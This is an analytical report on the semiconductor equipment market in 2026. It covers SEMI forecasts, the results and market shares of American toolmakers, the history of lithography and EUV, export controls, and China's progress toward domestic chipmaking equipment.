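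Growth then sped up, and billings (the value of the equipment that suppliers invoice in a period) reached $48.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 45 percent higher than a year earlier, 21 percent higher than in the previous quarter, and the third quarterly record in a row, according to EconoTimes' *AI Investment Drives SEMI's Semiconductor Equipment Sales Forecast to $279 Billion* (2026).

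SEMI publishes a full forecast twice a year and raised its outlook both times in 2026. In July, SEMI (2026) forecast sales of $165.9 billion for the year and said it had significantly raised its forecast for wafer fab equipment since the end of 2025. In December, it raised the 2026 figure to $182 billion and forecast $240 billion for 2027 and $279 billion for 2028.

| Forecast | July 2026 | December 2026 | Change |
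|---|---|---|---|
| All equipment, 2026 | $165.9bn | $182bn | +10% |
| All equipment, 2028 | $229.5bn | $279bn | +22% |
| Wafer fab equipment, 2026 | $143.9bn | $156.7bn | +9% |
| of which foundry and logic | $78.0bn | $80.4bn | +3% |
| of which DRAM | $38.8bn | $46.1bn | +19% |
| Test equipment, 2026 | $15.3bn | $17.7bn | +16% |
| Assembly and packaging equipment, 2026 | $6.7bn | $7.7bn | +15% |

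DRAM accounts for $7.3 billion of the $12.8 billion that SEMI added to its 2026 forecast for wafer fab equipment. Foundry and logic account for only $2.4 billion. The upgrade therefore depends mostly on memory makers, whose spending has been especially volatile.

Two upward revisions in a year show that SEMI had underestimated demand, but they don't show that the latest forecast is also too low. SEMI builds its forecasts partly from what equipment makers submit. Such forecasts are likely to be too low while orders are rising and too high when orders start to fall.

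### The three American firms

The latest quarterly results are strong at all three firms. KLA (2026) reported revenue of $4.14 billion, slightly above the midpoint of its forecast range. KLA's growth rate and next-quarter forecast in the table come from EconoTimes' *KLA Revenue Climbs 28.9% as Company Forecasts $4.7 Billion Quarter* (2026). Lam Research (2026) reported revenue of $6.72 billion for the June quarter, and its revenue rose another 22 percent in the September quarter.

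| Firm | Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth in a year | Forecast for next quarter | View of wafer fab equipment sales in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | October 2026 | $10.41bn | 53% | $11.1bn | Up more than 30% |
| Lam Research | September 2026 | $8.22bn | 54% | $8.6bn | Above $200bn |
| KLA | September 2026 | $4.14bn | 29% | $4.7bn | Above $200bn |

How fast a company's profit grew depends on the measure. Applied Materials' profit under standard accounting rules rose 43 percent to $2.72 billion, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). Its adjusted earnings per share, which leave out some items, rose 92 percent, from $2.17 to $4.16. Both are signs of a healthy company, but a fair comparison with a rival has to use the same measure for both companies.

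The three firms' outlooks for 2027 agree closely. If wafer fab equipment sales reach SEMI's forecast of $156.7 billion in 2026, growth of 30 percent would take them to about $204 billion in 2027. The firms sell to many of the same chipmakers and so hear about the same plans, which makes their agreement less reassuring than it would be if they had independent information.

Applied seems to believe its forecast. Dickerson told a conference in December that the company was planning for more growth than it had forecast publicly, Ehsan reports. Its largest customers now send it forecasts for the next eight quarters, and it plans to double its late-2026 output of systems by 2028. But according to EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026), Lam has said that shortages of some components and of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where fabs install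 their tools, could keep the industry from meeting demand.

### How much the boom proves

The boom is good evidence that American equipment makers are financially strong now, but weaker evidence of how they will do in a downturn, because equipment sales swing much more than chip output. SEMI expects growth to slow from 32 percent in 2027 to 16 percent in 2028, but doesn't forecast a fall in either year.

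A fall from that level need not be a disaster. If world sales reached $279 billion in 2028 and then dropped 14 percent, as Lam's revenue did in the last downturn, they would return to about $240 billion, still far above the 2026 level. A downturn would hurt a firm more if it had expanded expecting growth to continue. If Applied doubles its output as planned, it could be left with idle factory space and more staff than it needs. The next fall could also be deeper than the last, because this boom is so large.

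The industry also depends heavily on AI spending. SEMI expects sales of wafer fab equipment to grow by about $40 billion in 2026, with DRAM contributing $18 billion and foundry and logic $15 billion. It names AI accelerators and HBM among the main causes, though not all of the growth is for AI, since foundries also make phone processors. The fall in European purchases suggests that other kinds of demand are much weaker. If the big AI companies cut their spending sharply, other buyers seem unlikely to replace them soon.

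Dickerson said in November that demand for advanced chips was still "much higher than supply". If so, a modest cut in AI spending might only shorten the queue for tools. But shortages also give chipmakers a reason to order more tools than they need, to be sure of getting enough, and they may cancel the extra orders first if demand weakens. Sales figures can't show how many of these orders there are.

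Applied's slow start to 2026 is another reason for caution, though a weaker one than it first appears. Castellano reports that Applied's equipment revenue grew only 1 percent in the first half of the year, while Lam, KLA and ASML averaged 16 percent. These figures probably don't cover the same months. Applied Materials (2026) reported that total revenue fell 2 percent in the quarter to January, but its quarterly and annual totals imply that revenue over the next two quarters was about 18 percent higher than a year earlier. The 1 percent figure therefore seems to cover the six months to April, which would miss much of the upturn.

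By August, Applied Materials (2026) was reporting the fastest quarter-to-quarter growth in its history and predicting that it would outgrow the market in 2026. Dickerson now expects the company's systems sales to rise by more than 40 percent in the calendar year. If they rise by exactly 40 percent and the market grows by 34 percent, as SEMI now forecasts, Applied's share would recover from 17.9 percent to about 18.7 percent. If the market grew by only 23 percent, as SEMI forecast in July, the same sales would return Applied to its 2024 share.

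The same revision weakens Castellano's suggestion that the five largest equipment makers are outgrowing the rest of the industry. Castellano projects that their combined revenue will grow 36.5 percent in 2026 and compares this with the July forecast for the market. Under the December forecast, their market share would rise from about 71 percent to 72 percent, rather than to 79 percent.

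## Where American equipment makers lead and where they do not

Applied, Lam and KLA together have about 37 percent of the wafer fab equipment market, but their share varies widely by type of tool. American firms sell more than half of the world's deposition, dry-etching and polishing tools and almost none of its lithography machines.

### Market shares by type of tool

CSET compared countries' shares of the main tool markets in 2019 and 2024, assigning each company's worldwide sales to a single country.

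| Type of tool | American firms' share, 2024 | Change since 2019, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 65% | +28 |
| Deposition | 61% | Little change |
| Polishing | 60% | −7 |
| Dry etching | 59% | −4 |
| Testers for linear and discrete chips | 16% | −10 |
| Lithography | 4% at most | Little change |

Dutch firms make 79 percent of lithography equipment sales and Japanese firms make 17 percent, which leaves 4 percent for the United States and all other countries combined. Chinese firms now sell most of the testers for linear and discrete chips, which are simple parts such as amplifiers and single transistors.

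American firms have 61 percent of the deposition equipment market, Japanese firms 15 percent and Dutch firms 11 percent. The American share is 86 percent in physical vapour deposition and 78 percent in chemical vapour deposition, so it must be much lower in at least some of the remaining kinds. These include atomic layer deposition, the specialty of the Dutch firm ASM. The American lead may therefore be smaller in some of the tools that matter most for advanced chips.

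American firms lost almost 13 points of the market for dry stripping tools, but that market was worth only about $300 million in 2024, so the loss comes to less than $40 million a year. Their 4-point loss in dry etching tools, an $18.5 billion market, is worth about $740 million. Japan is the main rival in dry etching, with 29 percent of the market.

The US gain of 28 points in advanced packaging is the largest by any country in any category. Much of the gain probably comes from the growth of HBM, which needs etching and plating tools like those Lam sells. The category excludes bonding machines, which join the dies, so American firms could hold 65 percent of it and still depend on foreign suppliers for those machines.

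American companies are also strong in inspection and measurement tools. Yole Group, a market research firm, puts 2025 sales of these tools at more than $18 billion, about 14 percent of wafer fab equipment spending, and names KLA, Applied and Japan's Lasertec as the leaders.

CSET's market shares are based on TechInsights data, which combine the revenue each company reports with public information and TechInsights' own modelling. The data omit tools that a conglomerate makes only for its own use. They also don't show where each sale took place, which makes the American losses hard to interpret. In polishing, for example, Hwatsing accounts for nearly all of Chinese firms' 8-point gain in market share. If Hwatsing sold mainly to fabs in China, Applied could have kept its share everywhere else.

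CSET also warns that market share is a "lagging indicator of innovation" and a poor guide to what a particular company can do. Fabs keep reordering the tools they have qualified, so sales in 2024 partly reflect choices they made much earlier. A rival could have matched an American tool in 2024 without yet selling many of its own.

Newer figures are broken down by company rather than by type of tool. In Castellano's data, Applied's share fell from 22.2 percent in 2016 to 18.1 percent in 2019, then recovered to about 20 percent in 2022. By 2025 it had dropped to 17.9 percent, slightly below the 2019 low, though it could recover again.

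The gap in lithography substantially lowers the American share of the equipment market. Patterning tools, which include scanners and tracks, made up more than 26 percent of wafer fab equipment sales in 2024, according to Yole figures in DQIndia's *WFE market to hit $184 billion by 2030 for equipment and services*. If American firms sold no patterning tools and had 60 percent of everything else, their share of the whole market would be 0.60 × 0.74, or about 44 percent. Yole puts their actual share at 40 percent, close to the combined share of the three big firms and well below the 50 percent in VerWey's 2019 paper.

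### How American firms lost lithography

American firms once dominated lithography too. Early chipmakers used contact and proximity aligners, which held the mask against the wafer or just above it. Yields were often 10 or 20 percent and sometimes close to zero, according to Chip History's *Perkin Elmer*. In 1973 the American optics company Perkin-Elmer introduced an aligner that projected the mask's image onto the wafer from a distance. Word spread that Intel was getting yields of around 70 percent with it, and by the mid-1970s Perkin-Elmer was the industry's largest equipment supplier. Cobilt, which had led the market for the older aligners, tried and failed to build a projection machine. Applied Materials bought the company in 1981, SemiWiki reports.

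GCA, another American firm, led the next generation with the stepper, which projects the pattern onto one small area of the wafer, moves the wafer and repeats the exposure. Steppers could print finer patterns than aligners, but they processed fewer wafers an hour, so both kinds sold well for a few years.

The Japanese camera makers Canon and Nikon entered the business at about this time with different approaches, which Pieczulewski (1995) describes in *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Canon began in 1979 with an automated proximity aligner, a type that Perkin-Elmer's machine had supposedly made obsolete. It was so much better than earlier proximity aligners that many chipmakers bought it instead of a more expensive projection aligner or stepper. Nikon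 sold a stepper, competing directly with GCA.

The American share of the lithography market fell from 62 percent in 1982 to 21 percent in 1989, while the Japanese share rose from 38 to 70 percent. American firms' sales fell only slightly, from $240 million to $215 million, but world sales nearly tripled, from $415 million to $1.2 billion. These dollar figures imply slightly lower American shares, of about 58 and 18 percent.

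Much of that growth was in Japan. Fujitsu, Toshiba, Hitachi and NEC dominated the DRAM market, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Advancing miniaturization requires the use of steppers in lithography*, and were natural customers for Nikon and Canon. The museum also says the Japanese steppers performed better than GCA's. Pieczulewski adds that customers found American suppliers slow to respond to requests, while Nikon and Canon were good at steady improvement and service. A research project organised by the Japanese government helped the two firms indirectly, but Pieczulewski rejects the view, popular in Washington at the time, that they won because Japan had targeted the industry or shut out foreign competitors.

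In 1987 American chipmakers and the federal government set up SEMATECH, a research consortium meant to restore American chip manufacturing. It soon began to support struggling equipment makers, with GCA among the main recipients. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Computer Chip Venture Faces Setback* cites an estimate by Dan Hutcheson of the research firm VLSI Research that GCA received $60 million to $80 million over five years. The quality of GCA's machines improved sharply, and many people in the industry thought its newest stepper was better than anything Nikon or Canon sold.

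GCA still closed in 1993. The support had been $12 million to $16 million a year, about what a firm with a tenth of the 1989 market would spend on research at the rates now usual in the industry. More money might have helped, but GCA's main problem by then was probably finding customers. Fabs had spent years adjusting their processes to Japanese steppers, and chipmakers had good reason to worry that a company in trouble would not survive to service its machines. SEMATECH could fund a better stepper but had no easy way to make chipmakers buy it in volume.

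### How American research led to a Dutch machine

While GCA was losing customers, American laboratories were working on the technology that would later decide the lithography market. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates the first work to 1981, when American researchers tried to form images with soft X-rays, the radiation now called EUV. They intended to use it in microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT began to consider it for chipmaking in 1984. When he presented results in 1986, the audience seemed not to believe them.

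In the US, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories met similar doubts in 1986 when they proposed a soft X-ray tool to the government. The reviewers were "extremely negative" and thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres (100 nanometres).

Interest in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography grew after Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, proposed a complete system in 1988. By the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories and Bell Labs had demonstrated a system that used a laser-produced plasma as its light source. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started an advanced lithography programme in 1991. Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for EUV in 1992, and the Department of Energy began funding a national EUV programme in 1994.

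In 1997 a private company called EUV LLC took over much of the effort. It paid three government laboratories to reduce the technical risks and pass the results to industry, according to Gwyn and Wurm's *EUV LLC* (2008). The programme was planned for three years but ran for six. ASML also started its own EUV programme in 1997. A year later it formed a European consortium with the German optics maker Zeiss and the British firm Oxford Instruments, and in 1999 the consortium began working with EUV LLC, according to ASML's *Making EUV*.

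ASML shipped what it described as its first production-ready extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines in 2013, but products containing chips made with EUV went on sale only in 2019. Until then, EUV's backers had to keep paying for development while it brought in little revenue.

The laboratories could show that EUV worked, but they did not build scanners in quantity, so they needed an established manufacturer to take it up. GCA had closed. Perkin-Elmer's former lithography business, by then part of Silicon Valley Group, worked on EUV optics, but it was much smaller than its foreign rivals, and ASML bought Silicon Valley Group in 2001. That left ASML, Nikon and Canon as the plausible suppliers. Intel and other chipmakers wanted a machine that worked, and as VerWey points out, private supply chains develop around profit and reliability rather than national advantage.

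EUV was only partly an American invention. American institutions put in decades of work and hundreds of millions of dollars, but Kinoshita's work in Japan influenced the American laboratories from early on, and ASML and its European partners then spent years turning the research into a product. Some accounts, such as *How ASML Got EUV*, stress the American contribution and make it sound as if the United States gave the technology away. The loss of the American scanner makers in the 1980s and 1990s probably mattered more than any decision about EUV itself. If GCA had still been healthy, the laboratories would have had an obvious American company to work with.

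ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines, which cost a reported $350 million each in 2023. Customers pay that much partly because EUV requires fewer patterning steps. At the 7-nanometre node, one EUV exposure can replace three or four rounds of DUV patterning, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*. Nikon and Canon still sell DUV machines. A Nikkei Asia analysis republished by KrASIA names them and ASML as the only makers of commercially viable lithography equipment.

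### What American suppliers contribute to EUV

ASML reportedly makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine and relies on about 5,000 suppliers for the rest. The light source is the main American part. There, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and the resulting plasma gives off EUV light. Mirrors made by Zeiss then direct the light through a vacuum, because glass and air absorb it. VerWey lists two suppliers for the laser system, TRUMPF of Germany and Cymer of the United States.

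Cymer began as an American company, but ASML now owns it. American public research has also continued to help. In 2016, Livermore was working with ASML on computer simulations of the tin plasma to get more light from the source and reduce debris, according to LLNL's *Extreme EUV for Chip Manufacturing* (2016).

Most of the other American firms on VerWey's list supply things that a fab needs to use the machine. Applied makes tools that deposit and etch photomask layers, KLA makes tools that inspect masks for defects, and Entegris makes the pods that hold masks. DuPont and Lam supply photoresist materials. Applied and Veeco, both American, are the only listed suppliers of tools for coating mask blanks, the plates that become photomasks. For each of the other jobs, the list includes at least one foreign supplier, usually a Japanese one. For example, Tokyo Electron also makes tools that etch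 masks, and Lasertec also makes tools that inspect them. The United States therefore probably has the most influence over EUV through the light source and the tools that coat mask blanks.

### Three meanings of "American"

Cymer shows why it can be hard to say what counts as American equipment. The term may refer to tools from a company headquartered in the United States, tools built there, or tools used there. An etching tool that Lam builds in Malaysia and sells to TSMC in Taiwan meets only the first definition, while an ASML scanner in an Intel fab in Oregon meets only the third.

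Mattson, which makes stripping tools, is based in the United States, but CSET counts its sales as Chinese because its owner is in Beijing.

Companies headquartered in the United States earned 40 percent of the revenue from wafer fab equipment shipments in 2024, but only 12 percent of production took place in the country, according to Yole estimates reported by DQIndia. Even if American companies built every tool made in the United States, they would have made at least 70 percent of their equipment abroad.

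SEMI's figures imply that North America bought about 12 percent of the world's chip equipment in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. These shares are only roughly comparable with the production share, because SEMI's totals include testing and packaging equipment. Production and purchases both came to about 12 percent in 2024 by coincidence, since factories in the United States export most of their tools and American fabs import all their scanners.

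Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) finds that the industry's headquarters, factories and customers are distributed differently across regions. Yole attributes the gap between headquarters and production to factories in Southeast Asia. That can't be the whole explanation, because Europe, the Middle East and Africa had about a third of production, while companies headquartered there made only a quarter of sales. Some companies based elsewhere must also build tools in that region, as KLA does in Israel.

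Sales to China show how far production has moved. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese*, a study by a Washington think tank, compared two sets of numbers. One was the revenue that Applied, Lam and KLA earned from chip equipment in China, after subtracting service and other businesses. The other was the value of all such equipment exported to China from American soil, whoever made it. If *S* is the three firms' sales and *E* the exports, the ratio is

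$$R = \frac{S}{E}$$

The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, so sales and exports were nearly equal. It rose to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024. If the three firms accounted for all the exports, the share of their Chinese sales shipped from the United States would be 1/*R*, and would have fallen from 91 percent in 2016 to 67 percent in 2020 and 32 percent in 2024. Other companies also export from the United States, so the true shares were probably a little lower.

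The ratio is less informative about where the work takes place. If a factory in California sends half-finished equipment to Singapore for final assembly, customs records show an export to Singapore, and the finished tool reaches China as a Singaporean product. Some of the tool's value and some of the jobs behind it are still American.

Chinese customs data are consistent with this. In 2025 China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, KrASIA reports. Imports from Malaysia more than doubled from the year before, while direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third to about $2 billion. Imports from the three countries total only about $11 billion, and not all of that equipment came from American firms, yet Applied, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 fiscal years. Service revenue, factories in other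 countries such as Israel, and differences between fiscal and calendar years could account for the gap.

All three companies have built up production in Southeast Asia. Applied and KLA have committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam's biggest factory is in Malaysia. CSIS thinks export controls probably caused much of the shift. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that the main reason was to serve customers outside the United States better, and that Lam also needed more capacity than its American factories could provide. Both explanations could be right, since a company that needs a new factory can also consider export rules when choosing the site.

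### Which meaning matters

Factory jobs depend mostly on where the tools are built. When KLA builds a tool in Singapore, the assembly work is there, even though the profit goes to a company in California. Research jobs depend more on where companies have their laboratories, and Applied has just built a large research centre in Silicon Valley. Service engineers need to be near the customer's fab. American firms could therefore gain market share for years while adding few factory jobs at home.

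Legal control depends on how the government writes the rules. In 2020 an analyst asked KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, how a new export rule would affect sales to China. Wallace understood it to cover the tools KLA made in California, but KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Under a rule like that, whether a tool is covered depends on where it is made. The United States can also restrict foreign-made products that depend on American technology and limit the work that American citizens do for certain customers abroad, and those rules can apply to an American company's operations in Singapore.

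The location of an equipment maker's headquarters also matters because it determines which other government has a say over its exports. In 2019, the United States persuaded the Dutch government to cancel ASML's licence to export an EUV machine to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. It would not have needed Dutch help to block the sale if the manufacturer had been American and had built the machine in the United States.

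In a crisis that cut off trade, the tools already installed in American fabs would matter first, because they could keep making chips while spare parts lasted. Factories in the United States would matter next, because they could supply parts and replacements. An American headquarters would help least in the short run. Lam could not quickly move its Malaysian production to California, though it would have the designs and many of the engineers needed to rebuild it over time. The United States would not have even this starting point in lithography, because no American company has a scanner business to expand. If a fab in Arizona lost access to ASML's parts and engineers, it could turn only to Nikon and Canon for DUV machines and would have no other supplier of EUV machines.

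## How far China can replace foreign equipment

China depends on foreign suppliers for more kinds of tool than the United States does. A Chinese national science plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology as early as 2006. Chinese companies now make tools for most of the steps that a fab repeats on each wafer, but these tools can't always replace foreign ones.

### What counts as a replacement

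A Chinese tool fully replaces a foreign one only if it meets four conditions:

1. A Chinese company has built a working tool.
2. A fab has qualified it for a process step.
3. It runs at high volume with a good yield.
4. It does so at an advanced node, which for logic chips usually means 14 nanometres or below.

Years can pass between a tool's announcement and its use in a fab. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a state-owned scanner maker, announced a 28-nanometre scanner in 2023, but no fab has used it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Yield is a demanding test because small losses compound. If a fab switched to Chinese tools at 30 steps and each step spoiled an extra 1 percent of the chips, the fab would produce about 74 percent (0.99³⁰) as many good chips as before.

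China has come furthest in etching tools. Chinese memory makers use etching tools from AMEC, a Shanghai company, in high-volume production, according to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an analysis in the journal American Affairs. It also describes tools from NAURA, China's largest equipment maker, as central to the repeated DUV patterning that Chinese fabs use for their most advanced logic chips. Etching therefore seems to meet all four conditions for some steps, though public evidence doesn't show how many steps or what the yields are. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* gives a more cautious assessment. It describes the leading firms' 7-nanometre tools as early efforts and identifies the lack of close feedback from fabs as their biggest problem.

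China's progress in deposition tools is uneven. NAURA's share of the world market for physical vapour deposition tools rose from 1 percent in 2019 to 10 percent in 2024, according to CSET. Chinese firms had 7 percent of the market for chemical vapour deposition tools, and Piotech, a thin-film specialist, had gained nearly all of its share in two years. But Chinese firms had less than 1 percent of the market for atomic layer deposition tools, the type that matters most for advanced chips.

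Chinese firms' overall share of the deposition market rose from 2 percent in 2019 to 7 percent in 2024. Their share of etching and cleaning tools rose from under 3 percent to almost 9 percent. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) extends CSET's figures to 2025. The table combines the paper's market shares with the best evidence on how far Chinese firms have progressed with each type of tool.

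| Type of tool | Chinese firms' world share, 2025 | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | In use at the main Chinese logic and memory fabs |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | High volume in memory, some use in advanced logic |
| Deposition | 9.8% | Growing sales of common types, very few of atomic layer tools |
| Ion implantation | Up 2.8 points in a year | Growing sales, little evidence at advanced nodes |
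| Dry DUV lithography | 0.2% for all lithography | Sales of scanners for about 90 nanometres |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Included above | Trials in fabs |
| EUV lithography | None | Prototype |

These world shares understate Chinese firms' share of their home market. China bought about 37 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2025. If it bought the same share of etching and cleaning tools, and Chinese firms sold only at home, their 10.2 percent of the world market for those tools would equal about 28 percent of the Chinese market.

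The difference also helps explain an odd result in packaging and testing tools. Chinese firms lost world market share in every major category of these tools in 2025. Yet their share of the tools bought inside China rose from 19 percent in 2021 to 36 percent in 2025, according to estimates by the research firm MIR in 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Nikkei reporting. Demand probably grew faster in places where Chinese firms sell little, such as South Korea and Taiwan.

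### The official targets

In 2015 a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's industrial plan, set targets for chip equipment. CSIS lists five of them.

| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms supply half of process equipment for 90 to 32 nanometres | 2020 | Almost certainly missed |
| They supply half of 90-nanometre lithography machines | 2020 | Missed |
| They supply 30% of process equipment for 20 to 14 nanometres | 2025 | Probably missed |
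| China produces immersion DUV scanners | 2025 | Late |
| China produces EUV scanners | 2030 | Still open |

The judgements in the last column rest partly on inference, because nobody publishes localization rates for each node. A localization rate is the share of equipment purchases by fabs in China that goes to Chinese suppliers. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) puts the overall rate at 8 percent in 2021. If Chinese firms had supplied half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nanometres that year, those nodes could have made up at most about a sixth of all purchases, which seems too low. As for the target for 20 to 14 nanometres, CSIS found in 2024 that Chinese firms still sold almost entirely to fabs making older chips.

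Similarly, the research firm Bernstein expected in September 2024 that China would beat the plan's targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials.

China has done better against a later, looser government target, which was for 30 percent of equipment to be Chinese by 2025. The China Semiconductor Industry Association put the actual figure at 35 percent, up from 25 percent in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). TrendForce (2026) reports that the next goal is 70 percent for mature nodes by 2027.

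Officials also press chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese firms. *Innovation under Pressure* describes this as informal guidance that probably doesn't exist in writing. Officials usually reject proposals below 50 percent, but allow exceptions when Chinese tools are unavailable, especially for advanced chips.

### Why the estimates differ

CSIS put China's localization rate for 2023 at 9.6 percent, while Bernstein estimated 15 percent. CSIS reports both figures without reconciling them, but several differences in method could explain the gap.

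One reason the CSIS and Bernstein estimates of Chinese toolmakers' market share differ may be that they count different buyers. CSIS counts purchases by all customers operating in China, including foreign companies such as Samsung. An estimate limited to Chinese-owned fabs would probably be higher, since those fabs are under more pressure to buy Chinese tools. If both estimates used the same figure for Chinese toolmakers' sales, Bernstein's figure for total purchases would have to be 36 percent smaller than CSIS's.

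The choice of sellers also affects the estimate, because SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries don't publish the accounts CSIS would need to count them properly. If missing companies alone explained the gap, total Chinese sales would have to be 56 percent higher than CSIS estimated, which is a lot to attribute to them. Stockpiling could also have contributed, because Chinese chipmakers were buying foreign tools faster than they could install them. An estimate that counted only installed tools would therefore give Chinese suppliers a larger share.

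The estimates for 2025 show how much the method matters. In 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a Korean news report, the Chinese research firm JW Insights gives two figures for the same year. Chinese tools made up 23 percent of purchases by value but 35 percent of installed tools. Both can be right if Chinese tools are cheaper. If they make up a share *n* of the tools and a share *v* of the spending, the average price of a Chinese tool relative to a foreign one is

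$$p = \frac{v(1-n)}{n(1-v)}$$

If *n* = 0.35 and *v* = 0.23, *p* is about 0.55, so Chinese tools would cost a little over half as much as foreign ones on average. This is plausible because foreign purchases include scanners and other very expensive machines.

This calculation assumes that both figures describe tools added in 2025. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) is worded more like a description of new installations than of all the tools in the fabs. The Korean report treats the 35 percent as a share of all the tools, which is hard to believe. If the number of tools in Chinese fabs grew by a fifth during the year, about 85 percent of the new ones would have had to be Chinese to raise the Chinese share of the total from 25 to 35 percent.

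The best estimate of China's self-sufficiency rate in chipmaking equipment for 2025 is 21 to 23 percent by value. Yole puts it at 23.2 percent, and MIR puts it at 21 percent for front-end tools alone. Among those tools, MIR estimates 37 percent for etching and 30 percent for cleaning. Yole expects the overall rate to reach 39 percent by 2030, a slightly slower annual rise than between 2021 and 2025.

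Foreign suppliers' sales also suggest that the shift to domestic equipment is real. 芯智讯 reports that five large Japanese equipment makers sold 12 percent less in China in the year to March 2026 than the year before, their first such fall. Sales by the three that mainly make front-end tools fell 20 percent, although China's total equipment purchases hardly changed in 2025.

### Growing sales and thinner margins

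NAURA's revenue was 27.1 billion yuan, or about $4 billion, in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion yuan in all of 2020. AMEC's revenue rose 36.6 percent to 12.4 billion yuan in 2025, and Piotech's nearly doubled to 4.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year. These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*.

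The companies are still much smaller than the leading American ones. NAURA's revenue for those nine months was about the same as KLA's revenue from China alone in its 2025 fiscal year, and KLA earned twice that amount in other countries. Tom's Hardware's report that NAURA overtook KLA in 2025 to become the world's fifth-largest equipment maker therefore can't be right on total revenue. NAURA's total also includes equipment for solar cells and batteries, which industry sources told CSIS brought in about 18 percent of its revenue.

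Chinese equipment makers' margins have fallen as their sales have grown. NAURA's gross margin fell 2.8 percentage points to 41.4 percent in the first nine months of 2025, and AMEC's fell 1.9 points to 39.2 percent over the full year. At ACM Research, a cleaning specialist that does most of its business through a Shanghai subsidiary, gross margin fell 5.7 points to 44.4 percent. Charles Shi of Needham attributes the decline to Chinese suppliers undercutting each other for orders that used to go to foreign firms. Piotech's 27 percent fall in profit in the first half of 2025 came instead from the cost of new products that customers were still testing.

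The price war suggests that Chinese suppliers lack KLA's pricing power, even with officials steering orders to them. Their lower margins don't necessarily mean that they are failing, since a newcomer may accept low prices to get its first tools into a fab.

Nine of ten listed Chinese equipment makers increased their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026). Gross margins mostly didn't improve, and the two largest increases in profit came mainly from items unrelated to equipment sales.

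Levi Li (2026) reports in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that by November Chinese equipment makers had record orders stretching into 2027, driven by AI-related investment in memory, logic and packaging. Some of those sales may come late because component suppliers are struggling to deliver on time. Many equipment makers are also raising money and buying other companies to expand, Chen (2026) reports in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*.

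### Immersion DUV scanners

Lithography is the largest gap. SMEE's most advanced scanner on sale is a dry machine for about 90 nanometres. Even in i-line lithography, an older technique for simple chips, the company had only 4 percent of the world market in 2024. The industry association puts Chinese companies' share of lithography equipment in China at 18 percent, but most of that is packaging machines and scanners for old nodes.

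To print finer patterns with DUV light, a fab uses an immersion scanner, which has a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a Chinese company had begun making such machines. Reuters (Potkin, 2026) identified the company as Aishengna, a state-owned firm founded in Shanghai in 2023. Aishengna had taken in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. It planned to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

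This is closer to a pilot run than to the mass production both reports described. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines. ASML delivers about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year. Aishengna's machines still needed testing, and a source told Potkin that they were far from matching ASML's. Aishengna has met the first of the four conditions and is trying to meet the second.

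Aishengna's scanner can reportedly print 28-nanometre features in one exposure and finer ones by patterning a layer several times. Whether a fab can use it profitably also depends on how many wafers it processes an hour and how accurately it lines up each layer with the one below (overlay). Accurate overlay is particularly important when a layer is patterned several times, because errors from the separate exposures can add up. ASML's best immersion tools process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres, but Aishengna has published neither figure for its scanner.

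SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025 and aimed to put it on a production line from 2027. The Financial Times compared its design to that of a machine ASML introduced in 2008. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, SMIC has time to experiment because it already has enough ASML scanners for the critical layers of its 7-nanometre chips.

Parts could limit the scanners more than design does. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan and that supplier delays have limited output in 2026. SMEE said in November that Chinese suppliers provided more than 90 percent of the key components in its front-end scanners and that the machines were moving into volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). That claim doesn't establish how much Aishengna's immersion tool depends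 on foreign parts. A scanner made mostly of Chinese components may also be unable to work without a few foreign ones.

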